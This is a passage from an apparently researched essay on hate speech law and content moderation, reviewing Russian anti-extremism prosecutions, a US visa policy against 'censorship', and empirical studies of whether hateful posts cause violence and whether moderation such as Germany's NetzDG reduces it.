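SOVA Center gathers court decisions, classifies each statement by subject and judges whether the prosecution was justified. Its *Anti-Extremist Law Enforcement in November 2025* (2025) reports 547 known convictions for public speech so far that year, under Article 282 and several other laws. SOVA considered 146 of them (27%) wholly or partly inappropriate. That count leaves out some political cases, because SOVA puts many convictions for praising Ukrainian armed groups in a separate category. SOVA's *Counter-Extremism in 2025* (2026),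 which also covers banned organisations, reports that most cases involved opponents of the authorities, although a significant share of the speech cases concerned ethnic xenophobia. SOVA's information is incomplete, and the figures depend on its own classifications.

Russia may not be an example of a slippery slope. SOVA's director, Verkhovsky (2025), writes in *Examining Counter-Extremism and Religion during the Late Putin Era* that the country's anti-extremism legislation, which dates from 2002, covered both ordinary threats, such as incitement to hatred, and views that the authorities found unacceptable. On this account, the law was broad from the beginning, and officials used more of it as the regime hardened.

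Russian prosecutors can also use other laws. By SOVA's conservative estimate, courts sentenced at least 580 people in 2025 for calling for, justifying or promoting terrorism. That is well over half the number who faced criminal charges under Article 282 over six years. The Russian state could still have prosecuted most of its critics without a hate speech law, so Article 282 is better evidence of how bad the feared outcome can be than of how much a hate speech law adds to its probability.

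Even in Russia, legal limits on speech have loosened at times as well as tightened. In December 2025 the Supreme Court said that criticism of officials over their duties should not count as incitement to hatred, according to The Moscow Times (2025). This may not help many defendants. SOVA observed in 2019 that courts, including the Supreme Court itself, had often ignored the Court's earlier guidance on extremism.

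### Are democracies following?

Mchangama and Kosseff write that European democracies are moving closer to the authoritarian model, and that a steady expansion of laws against hate speech and extremism has led to crackdowns on critics of government. Yet nearly all their examples come from authoritarian states. To show a drift in Europe, they would need European cases over time showing that prosecutions of political critics have increased and that courts have let the convictions stand.

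The claim that democracies' laws give autocrats cover is better supported. In 2014 the Russian blogger Vladimir Luzgin wrote that the communists and Germany had jointly invaded Poland, and a court fined him 200,000 rubles under a law against rehabilitating Nazism. The law's sponsors had answered critics by pointing to similar laws in Germany, Austria and France. Verkhovsky confirms that the Russian government often argues this way. Such comparisons can make repression easier to defend abroad, but the Kremlin probably would not have tolerated Luzgin's account of the invasion even if France had no law against Holocaust denial.

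The essay also gives an example of what Volokh calls censorship envy. After people burned copies of the Koran in Denmark and Sweden in 2023, the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, a bloc of 57 states, demanded a ban. It argued that insulting religious symbols was incitement to hatred, which Article 20(2) of the International Covenant already required states to prohibit. The UN Human Rights Council then voted 28 to 12 for a resolution urging states to prosecute acts of religious hatred. So other censors did use a rule against hatred to support their case, though the bloc had been campaigning against blasphemy since well before 2011.

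Democracies did not invent the hate speech bans that autocrats now use, and some of the influence ran from autocracies to democracies. Stalin's constitution of 1936 made advocacy of racial or national hatred a crime, and the Soviet bloc and its allies later pushed Article 20 through the UN against Western opposition. Eleanor Roosevelt warned in 1950 that totalitarian states would exploit such bans, and she could cite communist governments that were already doing so.

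Mchangama co-wrote both NetzDG reports, *Scope Creep* and this essay. The laws and policies are public, so his advocacy does not make the findings wrong. But one small group decided what counted as a copy of NetzDG or an expansion of a platform's rules, so the four publications are not four independent confirmations.

### Suppression in the name of fighting censorship

The United States has meanwhile seen a slide that began with a policy against censorship. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials responsible for censoring protected expression in the United States. The internal memorandum behind the policy also covered foreigners "complicit in" censorship, but its examples were mostly government actions, such as threatening users with arrest or fining platforms. The State Department first applied the policy to a justice of Brazil's Supreme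 Court and several of his colleagues and relatives.

By December the policy went much further. The State Department sent a cable telling consular officers to check the work histories of applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies typically use. If an applicant had been involved in fact-checking, content moderation or trust and safety, officers were to pursue a finding of ineligibility. That month Rubio barred five people from the country. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Musk about illegal content on X. The others worked for private organisations. They included Imran Ahmed, whose Center for Countering Digital Hate publishes research on hateful posts, and two leaders of HateAid, a German charity that helps targets of online abuse get it removed. Ahmed was a lawful permanent resident of the United States, and Rubio had declared him deportable.

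An association of researchers sued, and in July 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy while the case continues (*Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, 2026). The court found that the government was likely discriminating by viewpoint, because foreigners who called for less moderation faced no comparable threat. Government lawyers said the policy applied only to people who helped foreign states censor, but they could not connect the private researchers and charity leaders to any such state. The court concluded that the policy had "no clear stopping point short of the field itself".

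The court did not rule on whether any of the five may be excluded or deported, and it accepted that the government has a legitimate interest in acting against foreign officials who force American platforms to suppress speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute represents the researchers, and the docket on its page *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* lists an order of 4 November 2026 that settled a dispute over the scope of the suspension in their favour.

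By then, some of the association's foreign members had narrowed their research or stopped speaking in public, and the association had suspended its in-person events in the United States. Critics attribute this kind of chilling effect to moderation, but here a government policy against "censorship" caused it. The court also noted a press report that the State Department itself had investigated whether EU member states were misusing the DSA to censor online content and found "no evidence" of it.

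The policy expanded from Brazilian judges to German charity workers in about five months, and the documents link each step to the original policy. Few of the hate speech cases are as well documented. The vagueness of "censorship" largely made this expansion possible, as the vagueness of "social group" did in Russia. Overreach by regulators and platforms may have provoked the policy, as critics of moderation might argue, but officials who objected to removals could have targeted only the people with the power to order them.

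### Which mechanisms have evidence

Set against the mechanisms that Volokh's work suggests, the record is uneven.

| Mechanism | Evidence | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude change | Politicians in Malaysia and Russia defended new restrictions by citing European laws | Laws |
| Demands for equal treatment | Muslim-majority states used the ban on incitement to argue for a ban on Koran burning | Laws |
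| Political momentum | European officials asked platforms for more after the 2016 agreement | Platform rules |
| Small-change tolerance | Platform policies widened over successive revisions, for reasons not yet established | Platform rules |
| Lowered cost | Fingerprinting passed from child abuse images to terrorist material | Detectors |
| Enforcement need; administration cost | None in these cases | – |

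The first two rows have the best support, though it is easier to show that politicians used an argument than that it persuaded anyone. The growth of platform rules is well documented, but not its causes. Detectors have the least evidence, and none of it shows a company or government using a system built to find hate speech to target another kind of opinion.

That could be because it has seldom happened, or because outsiders would struggle to see it, since platforms do not publish the millions of posts they delete.

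## What harm does online hate speech do to the people it targets?

While the domino-effect objection concerns speech that people may lose later, defenders of removal say that hateful posts are already harming their targets. They describe four kinds of harm: distress that makes targets withdraw, silencing, the loss of public assurance that targets have equal standing, and prejudice or violence that the posts stir up in other people.

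A single post can do some of this harm, but much of it would take many posts. This matters because a detector scores each post separately. Suppose a platform deletes posts that score above 0.95 and leaves up those that score below 0.60. It would delete a slur that scored 0.97, even if only three people were going to see it, but it would leave up 200 posts a day calling a minority a burden on the country if each scored 0.55.

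Philosophers also distinguish "assaultive" hate speech, such as a slur shouted at someone from a passing car, from "propagandistic" hate speech, which members of a group often address to each other, as in a Ku Klux Klan newsletter. Online, a post written for sympathisers can easily reach the people it disparages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katharine Gelber and Luke McNamara interviewed targets of racism and found that the distinction was often unclear in the targets' everyday experience.

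### Distress and withdrawal

*Words That Wound* (1993), a book by American legal scholars, compared hateful speech to a weapon. Richard Delgado described the immediate emotional distress it causes. Mari Matsuda was also concerned that targets then change their behaviour to avoid more abuse and so take less part in society. On a platform, that could mean hiding one's religion or closing an account.

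Gelber and McNamara's interviews support both descriptions. Interviewees described harms that lasted and that built up over repeated incidents. But interviews cannot show how common such harm is, or how the same people would have fared without the abuse.

*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, a 2025 systematic review, covers 55 studies of how exposure affects individuals and communities. Twenty-five were correlational, 22 were randomised experiments and eight were non-randomised experiments. Most took their data from individuals, for example through self-report. A correlation between seeing hateful posts and feeling anxious is hard to interpret, because anxious people may notice or remember more of them. Random assignment solves that problem, but researchers cannot ethically assign someone to years of abuse. Participants may also read hateful posts in a different role from a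 target's. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (2025), participants judged posts as a moderator would, and the researchers acknowledge that this might affect how they perceived the posts.

Sceptics think the harm is exaggerated. Morrison collects their arguments, many from the American civil liberties lawyer Nadine Strossen, in *Little Evidence That Hate Speech Causes Real World Harm*. Strossen stresses that people differ widely in what they find hurtful, and that the setting, the speaker's apparent intent and the support of friends all affect how they react. The psychologist Pamela Paresky goes further and argues that the belief that words do harm causes the harm.

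Strossen's main evidence is a study by Laura Leets, a communication researcher at Stanford. Leets asked Jewish and LGBT students to read real antisemitic or homophobic slurs and say how they would have responded as the target. A common answer was that the slur would have had no effect on them in the short or long run. Many thought the speaker deserved pity for being ignorant or insecure.

Morrison describes the students in this study as "subjected to" hate speech, but they were imagining the attack, and people can misjudge how they would react. A minority did expect to be hurt, at least at first. Even a small minority can be a large number of people online. If a post reached 100,000 members of a group and upset 5% of them, it would upset 5,000 people.

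Another objection is that hate speech causes only distress, not harm. Julian Adorney, a writer whom Morrison cites, argues this and reserves the word "harm" for violations of rights, such as a punch in the nose. The philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm more broadly, as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. A councillor who resigns to escape abuse may have suffered harm under this definition, even if she is no longer upset.

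There is good reason to believe that hate speech distresses many of its targets, but there is weaker evidence about how long the distress usually lasts and how much of it any particular post causes. A single threat or slur sent directly to someone can plausibly hurt them, while lasting withdrawal seems to depend more on repetition.

### Silencing

If hateful posts stop their targets from speaking, deleting the posts may protect free expression as well as restrict it. The philosopher Caroline West therefore argues that the dispute is partly between competing claims to free speech, not only between one person's speech and another's wellbeing.

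The best-known account of silencing comes from Rae Langton, who drew on J. L. Austin's theory that people perform acts by speaking, such as ordering or refusing. She described three ways of silencing someone:

- Threats can prevent a person from saying anything.
- A person can speak and be understood but fail to achieve what they wanted, as when a meeting hears an objection and ignores it.
- Hearers can fail to recognise what the speaker is doing. Langton's example was a woman who says "no" to sex. If pornography has taught a man that "no" is part of a sexual script, he does not hear a refusal, and she cannot refuse in the usual way.

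Critics question whether a speech act is cleanly separable from its effects on the audience, since refusing, for example, seems to depend on some response from the hearer. Ishani Maitra avoids relying on this separation by using H. P. Grice's theory of communication, in which a speaker succeeds when the hearer recognises what the speaker intends. She therefore treats silencing as a failure of communication.

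Charles Lawrence, another contributor to *Words That Wound*, applied the idea to race. He argued that racist speech leads audiences to give less credit to what Black people say, so that they reject ideas from a Black speaker that they would accept from a white one. Suppose a Roma man posts that the police refused to record an assault on him. Readers who have seen many posts calling Roma people liars may assume he is making it up. Laura Caponetto calls this "sincerity silencing", because the audience wrongly thinks the speaker is insincere. Her definition requires this mistake to be systematic, so one suspicious reader would not be enough. One hateful post would probably not be enough either, because it would add very little to a prejudice that many readers share.

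Lawrence argued that slurs in a direct attack can immediately provoke fear, rage or shock, which interfere with a reasoned reply. If he is right, the common advice to answer hate speech with more speech puts the greatest burden on the people least able to follow it right after an attack.

However, a target who stays silent may have chosen to. In Leets's study, 83% of participants considered silence a strong response. Strossen also cites an annual survey of new American college students, in which Black and other minority students entering in 2015 reported record intentions to speak out and join protests. She takes this as evidence that hate speech prompts engagement more than withdrawal. But the survey measured plans, and the figures she cites do not compare students who had and had not received abuse. Someone might also join a campus protest but stop posting online.

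The evidence that hate speech drives some of its targets out of public discussion is mostly testimony. Philosophers have argued in detail that hate speech also changes how audiences hear the people it targets, but most of that literature is about pornography and sexual refusal, and few studies have measured the effect for hateful posts.

### The assurance of equal standing

Most members of a majority can enter a shop or send a child to school without wondering whether the people there accept them as equals. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that members of minorities are entitled to the same assurance, and that public hate speech undermines it. He uses "dignity" to mean a person's basic social standing as an equal with the same rights as everyone else. A flyer that reads "Muslims Out!" can therefore attack a Muslim's dignity even if it doesn't upset him.

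Waldron argues that the harm accumulates, calling hate speech "a sort of slow-acting poison, accumulating here and there, word by word". This makes any particular deletion harder to justify, since the assurance would survive almost any one post. A defender can answer that one car barely affects a city's air, yet governments still set a limit that every car must meet. The comparison works only if a platform can identify which posts contribute to the problem, and a post's contribution to social exclusion is much harder to measure than a car's exhaust.

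Mary Kate McGowan argues that some hate speech enacts a discriminatory rule, much as a hotel does when it puts up a "Whites Only" sign. Putting up the sign is itself an act of discrimination, apart from any discrimination it causes later. On this view, nobody needs to prove the later effects of such speech before restricting it. But a hotel's owner decides who gets a room, and an anonymous user has no comparable power over anyone. The argument therefore fits a landlord's advertisement or a group administrator's rule better than most hateful posts.

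Evidence can help show whether hateful posts weaken Waldron's assurance, though no experiment can settle the moral question of whether people are entitled to it. There is little direct evidence. *Understanding Online Hate Speech as a Motivator and Predictor of Hate Crime* (Cahill, Migacheva and colleagues, 2019) cites research on young people in Finland that linked exposure to online hate with distrust. But distrustful people may also come across more hateful material, and general trust is only a rough measure of confidence in one's equal standing. Laws, employers and neighbours affect that confidence too, so the same post could do more damage in a town where officials already treat the targeted group badly.

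### Violence: the German outages

The best-known evidence that hateful posts lead to violence comes from *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, by the economists Müller and Schwarz (2019). They studied Germany from January 2015 to February 2017, during and after the arrival of about a million refugees. Two German organisations recorded 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in that period. Most involved damage to refugees' homes, but 534 were assaults and 225 were arson.

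Müller and Schwarz measured how prominent anti-refugee feeling was on Facebook each week by counting posts containing the word "Flüchtling" (refugee) on the page of Alternative for Germany (AfD). The far-right party let users post there freely and set no explicit rules against hateful comments. The weekly count ranged from 2 to 259. They estimated how exposed each of 4,466 municipalities was by finding the home towns of almost 40,000 people who had been active on the page.

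The study tested whether attacks increased more in places with many AfD page users during weeks with many posts about refugees. For example, between a quiet week and a busy one, attacks might rise from 10 to 12 in towns with few users and from 10 to 16 in towns with many. News that stirred up the whole country could explain a rise of two in both groups, so the study measured the extra rise, which is four in this example. In the real data, for two cities that differed in AfD page use as much as Bochum and Hannover, the extra rise was about 35% of the average attack rate.

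That is still a correlation. Towns with many AfD page users might have more people ready to attack refugees whenever refugees are in the news. The party's share of the vote did not explain the pattern, but an unmeasured factor could have.

Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at what happened when people lost access, using eight major Facebook outages across Germany and 313 cases in which a municipality had severe internet disruption in a given week. An outage reduces what people see on Facebook without changing who lives in a town or the national mood. During the outages, the extra rise in attacks in towns with many Facebook users essentially disappeared. It should have continued if Facebook merely reflected local hostility. The outages also help rule out that the attacks were causing the posts, since cutting off access should then have reduced posting but not violence.

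Other checks supported the same conclusion. Posts on the AfD page about Muslims, Jews or the European Union did not predict attacks on refugees. The main result held when Müller and Schwarz measured general Facebook use by activity on the page of the chocolate spread Nutella. The link weakened in weeks when Brexit, Donald Trump's election or a football championship held the public's attention.

The size of the effect is much less certain. In the 2019 draft, the attack rate was about 40% lower than average in weeks with Facebook outages and 70% lower during local internet outages. But an average municipality had only 0.007 attacks a week, so the 313 municipality-weeks with internet outages would normally have had only about two attacks in total. When Müller and Schwarz replaced the real internet outages with 500 sets of random ones, 97% of the sets gave a weaker result. Chance is an unlikely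 explanation for the drop, but there were too few attacks to estimate its size precisely.

The outages also don't show whether the attacks were prevented or postponed, since someone who stays home during an outage might set fire to a shelter the following week. An outage blocks far more than hateful posts, including news, private messages and plans to meet. The study shows that access to Facebook probably contributed to violence when hostility was high, but it does not isolate the effect of posts that a hate speech policy would forbid. Many posts containing the word "refugee" would break no such policy. The study also doesn't test the effect of individual posts, because it measures posts only as a weekly total for the whole country.

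### Violence elsewhere

*Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019) covers a longer period and estimates how the social network VKontakte (VK) affected hate crime in Russian cities. VK began in 2006 among students at Saint Petersburg State University and spread early in the cities those students came from. The paper uses this pattern to estimate VK's effect, after allowing for how many students each city sent to the university in other years. In cities where a nationalist party had been most popular before VK existed, 10% more VK use led to 21.7% more ethnic hate crime, but VK had no effect where the party had minimal support. The effect was stronger for crimes with several perpetrators, which suggests that VK helped people who already wanted to commit violence find each other.

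That would be a harm of social media, but deleting slurs might do little to prevent it, because people can arrange an attack in neutral language. Bursztyn and colleagues also note that the German result could reflect attacks shifting to days with more xenophobic content, without any lasting increase in their number.

Evidence from the United States is mixed. *Group Salience, Inflammatory Rhetoric, and the Persistence of Hate Against Religious Minorities* reports that anti-Muslim hate crime fell sharply after the media and online communities turned their attention away from Muslims in mid-2017, while violent hate crime against Jews rose at nearly the same time. Weekly changes in online extremists' choice of target group helped predict later changes in hate crime. Because the changes in speech came first, it is less likely that the crimes alone drove the speech, but a third factor, such as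 a political campaign, could have driven both.

Cahill and colleagues compared more than 1.8 million tweets from Los Angeles County with recorded hate crimes. Areas with more tweets attacking a religion had more religious hate crime, but areas with more tweets that the software labelled anti-Black had less racial hate crime. The researchers suspect that the software distorted the second result by mistaking Black users' friendly uses of a reclaimed slur for hate speech. Some members of the team had earlier found a more consistent link between hateful tweets and hate crime in London, using tweets from 2013 and 2014. By the time of the Los Angeles study, Twitter had banned hateful conduct and many frequent offenders had moved to other sites.

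Sceptics point to causes other than hateful posts. Morrison cites a study of the Netherlands from 2015 to 2017, in which Laura Jacobs and Joost van Spanje found that terrorist attacks and news about immigration increased non-violent hate crime. Terrorist attacks had only a modest effect on violent hate crime, and only in one of their models. They also found tentative evidence that speeches by anti-immigration politicians had an effect. German research also suggests that publicity outside social media matters. RFBerlin's *When Far-Right Protests Get More Attention, Hate Crimes Rise* (2026) found that highly visible far-right protests led to more violence against minorities, including far from the protest, while newspaper coverage of counter-protests reduced hate crime elsewhere.

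Defenders of removal often mention genocide, and Morrison's objection to this has some force. He cites the political scientist Scott Straus, who found that radio broadcasts reached only a small share of Rwandans and that the first violence did not follow the pattern of radio coverage. But Bursztyn and colleagues cite work by David Yanagizawa-Drott, which found that the radio propaganda did affect the killing. In any case, broadcasts that senior government officials used to promote killing are a poor guide to the effects of ordinary users' posts in a country at peace.

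### Does hate speech create hostility or reveal it?

Hateful posts might also change the attitudes of people who would never commit a crime. Wiktor Soral and colleagues proposed that repeated exposure desensitises people, so that hateful language starts to seem normal and bias against the targeted group grows. *Online interventions for reducing hate speech and cyberhate*, a 2022 review, accepts this as a reason to be concerned about effects on majorities as well as minorities. *Hate Speech Epidemic* (2020) extends the idea into a theory in which frequent exposure affects people's emotions, behaviour and sense of what is acceptable. In a 2023 experiment, *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms of the ability to understand others' pain*, participants who had read hate speech responded less to other people's suffering. This laboratory result fits the theory, but it does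 not show that exposure leads to discrimination or assault.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that gives sceptics better support. Kalra worked with an Indian video platform to replace the personalised feeds of 2 million users with randomly chosen posts, while 6 million others kept their usual feeds. Over a month, users with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts, defined as political posts that software rated as abusive and that attacked or threatened Muslims. If exposure shapes attitudes, these users' attitudes should have softened, but a survey found no difference in political attitudes between the groups. The survey was precise enough to rule out a change as small as five percentage points.

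The users also sought out the content that the algorithm had stopped showing them, and they became 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. Kalra estimates that cutting exposure by 1% reduces sharing by only 0.16%, and concludes that existing tastes drive most of this behaviour. On this view, hateful posts mostly reveal existing hostility rather than create it.

But the change in exposure was small. The average user in the comparison group saw 19 toxic posts in a month, so a 27% cut removed about five. Users who had seen the most toxic content before the experiment had a larger reduction, from 38 posts to about 19. A month-long experiment cannot show the effects of years of exposure, especially on people whose views are still forming.

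The Russian study did find a long-run change in attitudes. Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 people with a method that let them admit to disliking some ethnic groups without revealing their answer to the researchers. Each respondent saw a list of statements and reported only how many they agreed with. A random half of such a sample might see one extra statement, about disliking some ethnicities, and the difference in the average count would show the share who agreed with it. With 10% more VK use in a city, that share rose by 9.5%. But VK use made no significant difference when the researchers asked directly, so people had become both more hostile and more inclined to hide it.

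This study measured VK's overall effect, so it does not show how much of the change came from hateful posts. Together with the evidence from the German outages, it suggests that social media amplifies hostility most where hostility is already common. As sceptics argue, the posts are rarely the original cause, but by amplifying hostility they can still lead to additional attacks. Those attacks do no less harm when the attacker already held the same opinions.

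The sceptics' distinction also matters less for the other harms. A woman who learns from a post that her neighbours want her gone may be frightened, and may lose confidence that they see her as an equal, even if the post changed nobody's mind. Some people in her position would rather know, while others would say they already knew and are hurt by seeing it said in public without consequence.

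## Does moderation reduce the harm, and does it require deletion?

Even if hateful posts do harm, moderation may not reduce it. A platform might delete a post after most of its readers have seen it, or drive its author to another site. Germany offers the best test so far, because NetzDG gave large platforms a strong financial reason to act on complaints about hateful posts. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) compares both tweets and attacks on refugees before and after the law. Müller and Schwarz also wrote the study of the Facebook outages, which shares some of its data with this one.

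The law did not require automated detectors, so the study shows what happened when platforms came under pressure to moderate more by any means. It does not isolate the effect of automated removal.

### What happened to the posts

The researchers collected 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for refugee and scored them with Perspective, a Google detector that rates the "toxicity" of a text from 0 to 1. The score is roughly the share of readers who would find the text rude or disrespectful. "I don't like refugees" scores 0.41 and "Refugees are trash" scores 0.80.

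To separate the law's effect from changes in the news, Jiménez Durán and colleagues measured how much more toxicity fell among the users the law was most likely to affect than among everyone else. They ran this comparison separately for the quarter of users whose tweets had been most toxic before the law and for people who followed the AfD on Twitter. The toxicity of refugee-related tweets fell by 19% in the most toxic quarter and by about 5% among AfD followers.

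The 5% figure is probably more reliable. The most toxic quarter will include some people who were in an unusually angry period, and their average would tend to drop afterwards even without the law. Calmer users would tend to drift upwards for the same reason, making the law's apparent effect larger still. The comparison based on AfD followers largely avoids this problem, because following a party doesn't depend on how angry someone's tweets were in those months.

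Even a fall of 19% is modest. It is about the difference between "refugee scum must be removed from Germany" and "these refugees should get out of Germany", which drops the insult but keeps the demand. This may reassure people who worry about political speech, but it might not reassure a refugee. On Waldron's account, the politer tweet could still undermine her assurance that others accept her as an equal.

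The researchers could collect only tweets that still existed, so a tweet that Twitter deleted looks the same in their data as one that nobody wrote. Twitter received almost 500,000 complaints under NetzDG in 2018 and removed at least 50,000 tweets. Some users probably also toned down what they wrote. Defenders would call this deterrence, and critics would call it a chilling effect where the unwritten tweets were lawful.

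*Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) estimates the effect of NetzDG by comparing Germany with Austria, where users write in the same language and had to follow the same Twitter rules, but the law did not apply to them. The study used about 160,000 tweets on migration and religion from 602 followers of the AfD in Germany and 735 followers of Austria's right-wing populist Freedom Party who lived outside Germany. After the law, toxicity fell by about 5% in the German group relative to the other. The number of tweets attacking people's identity fell by 11%, or about one fewer per user every three months.

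The two studies agree closely, although both rely on Perspective and both look at AfD followers on Twitter. On a scale of 0 to 100, average toxicity fell from 45.4 to 42.0 in the German group and rose from 40.3 to 42.8 in the Austrian group, so part of the difference comes from the Austrian increase. The estimate therefore assumes that German tweets would also have become more toxic without the law. Similar trends in the two groups before 2018 give some support to that assumption.

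Twitter maintained that NetzDG had not increased deletions, because its own rules already covered most of the illegal content. Andres and Slivko reply that those rules also applied in Austria and so cannot explain a fall in Germany alone. They think users censored themselves. An earlier conference paper, *Regulation of Hate Speech and Hatefulness on German Twitter* (Slivko and Andres, 2021), traced the change to users with many followers and to users who tweeted rarely but had been very toxic.

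Self-censorship may affect some people more than others. Bao and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Takedowns*, argue that people adjust what they write to the rules they expect, and that stricter controls on toxicity can encourage the ideological majority while silencing the minority. If so, the average post could improve while people with unpopular opinions withdrew.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues found few signs that users withdrew after the law. The most toxic users tweeted as much as before, and more about refugees. Complaints about censorship did not rise much. However, terrorism and the topic of Turkey and refugees, both important to the AfD's voters, took up a smaller share of German tweets after the law, while antisemitism and feminism took up more. This part of the study had no comparison group, so the shift could be the loss of political speech that critics fear, or it could reflect a change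 in the news.

The platforms that NetzDG covered also gained 8.1% more users in Germany than expected. The researchers based this estimate on a comparison of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube with Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia, which the law did not cover, in Germany and 35 other countries. Perhaps people who had stayed away because of abuse came back, which would fit West's argument that there is free speech on both sides of the dispute. But Germany was the only country with the law, so the figure could also reflect anything else that made social media grow faster there.

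### What happened to refugees

Jiménez Durán and colleagues tested whether the law reduced violence, using data on 10,080 anti-refugee incidents across 4,466 German municipalities. If online hatred contributes to attacks, the law should have reduced them most where many people followed the AfD's Facebook page. Incidents did fall further in those places, by about 1% for each standard deviation of exposure (roughly the typical gap between a municipality's exposure and the average).

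This method detects only differences between towns. If the law had reduced attacks equally in every town, the estimate would have been zero. The 1% is therefore not the law's total effect on Germany.

The result depends on the assumption that, without the law, attacks would have followed the same trend in towns with many AfD followers as in towns with few. The trends were similar before the law. Attacks might still have subsided faster in far-right areas as the refugee crisis passed, but Jiménez Durán and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. The large inflow of refugees had ended in March 2016, more than a year before the law. And if far-right areas had been calming down generally, attacks should also have fallen further where more people voted for the AfD, but the estimate for AfD voting had the opposite sign.

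To estimate the national effect, the researchers built a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of 21 other countries whose combined rate of hate crime had closely followed Germany's until 2017. From 2018 to 2020, the real Germany had roughly 250 fewer violent hate crimes a year than the synthetic one. As a check, they repeated the comparison as if each of the other countries had passed the law instead, and Germany's drop stood out from the rest.

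This estimate is less secure than the comparison of towns. Lithuania made up 55% of the synthetic Germany, although leaving it out did not change the result. More seriously, Germany was emerging from an exceptional wave of attacks on refugees, and some of the drop may have been a return to normal that would not be expected in the other countries. The researchers found no similar drop in homicides, which makes a general decline in violence unlikely but does not rule out a decline specific to attacks on refugees.

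Jiménez Durán and colleagues suggest that the law prevented attacks by making them harder to organise, because its estimated effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one. Moderation does not seem to have changed many people's attitudes to refugees. A German survey questioned the same people in 2016 and 2018, and those who used social media every week did not become more favourable to refugees than those who did not. This was also true among AfD supporters.

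The evidence for that explanation is thin. The researchers could establish the number of attackers in only 9% of incidents. Group attacks seem to have been more common than lone ones among those incidents, so the two kinds may have fallen by similar proportions. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found that tweets became less threatening, but Andres and Slivko found no significant change in threats, which they think Perspective detects poorly.

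NetzDG probably made German Twitter slightly less abusive and prevented some attacks. But Jiménez Durán and colleagues write that their study "does not and cannot evaluate the full schedule of costs and benefits". They note that Germany fell from third place in 2016 to seventeenth in 2020 in a freedom of expression index based on expert opinion, though they cannot tell whether NetzDG contributed.

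Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, defend moderation more firmly but want clear, narrow rules based on existing law. They accept that removing posts may distort online discussion, and suggest that language models could soften hateful wording instead.

### Do the authors move elsewhere?

NetzDG applied mainly to large platforms, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, has studied how the German far right used smaller ones to avoid the law. ISD's *Escape routes* (2022) uses the term "alternative platforms" for sites that attract people who are, or feel, unwelcome on the large platforms because of their political views. ISD (2024) extended this work to the pandemic, when far-right groups tried to take advantage of opposition to lockdowns.

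Andres and Slivko cite a study which found that after Reddit banned two hateful communities, some members used fewer hateful terms and others left the site.

Whether moving hate speech from Facebook to a private channel reduces the harm depends on the kind of harm. Facebook users no longer come across the posts, so they are spared the distress. But people planning an attack might prefer the private channel, where nobody will argue with them or report them.

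The German figures count attacks regardless of which platform the attackers had been using. Attacks fell more in the towns with the most AfD followers than elsewhere, which suggests that moves to other platforms did not cancel out the law's benefit. However, the figures stop at the end of 2019, before the pandemic, so they cannot show whether the benefit lasted as the alternative platforms grew.

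### Hiding posts instead of deleting them

Nearly all large platforms filter posts, but there is little public evidence about the effects. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours who join with their real names and addresses. Each trial had 100,000 users, and Nextdoor turned the filter on for half of them.

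In the 2022 trial, Nextdoor hid a comment only after a member had reported it and a detector had predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. Many people had read these comments by then, so views of offensive comments fell by just 12%. The trial that began in late 2023 used Perspective to score posts and comments almost as soon as they appeared, and hid from the newsfeed any that scored 0.70 or more. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Neither trial's filter significantly changed how often people visited, how much they posted or how much offensive content they wrote.

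Grüning and Katsaros conclude that a weak filter cannot explain why the first trial found no effect, since a far stronger filter had no effect either. But people saw little offensive content to begin with, which the percentages obscure.

| Trial | Filtered content | Average views per user without the filter | Average views per user with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, over 30 days | Offensive comments | 2.35 | 2.07 |
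| 2023–24, over 60 days | Offensive posts | 0.085 | 0.004 |
| 2023–24, over 60 days | Offensive comments | 0.237 | 0.071 |

The stronger filter reduced the average user's exposure to "offensive" content by about a quarter of a view over 60 days, slightly less than the weaker filter had over 30. Few people would visit a site more often or write more politely because of so small a change. The trials give platforms good reason to think that filtering won't drive users away. They provide much less evidence about its effect on someone who receives dozens of hateful replies a day. They also measured behaviour rather than distress, and "offensive" includes much rudeness that isn't hate speech.

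Deletion changed behaviour on Facebook. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, analysed 412 million comments by American adults. Facebook automatically scored comments for violence and incitement, hiding those above one threshold and deleting those above a higher one. Comments just above and just below a threshold are much alike, so comparing them comes close to an experiment. If the deletion threshold were 0.90, for example, Facebook would normally delete a comment that scored 0.901 and hide one that scored 0.899, even if the two were equally aggressive.

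People whose comments Facebook deleted broke the rules less often afterwards. They also commented less at first, but their rule-breaking stayed lower even after their activity gradually returned to its old level. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting a comment also reduced later violations by other participants. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on its author or on the thread.

Platforms may not have to delete posts to change behaviour. When Facebook deleted a comment, it sent the author a warning, and it suspended people for a day if they had another recent violation. It did neither when it hid a comment. Grüning and Katsaros think the message to the author accounts for the difference in behaviour. If they are right, a platform could hide a post, explain why, and get much of the same benefit. Nobody has yet tested this directly.

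The warning cannot explain all of the improvement in behavior, because the other participants in a thread never saw it and Facebook gave them no sign that it had deleted anything. They probably behaved better because there was no aggressive comment to answer. The study counted only violations that Facebook's systems later hid or deleted, so it could not distinguish people who had become more civil from people who had learned to evade the detector.

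### Prompts and personal filters

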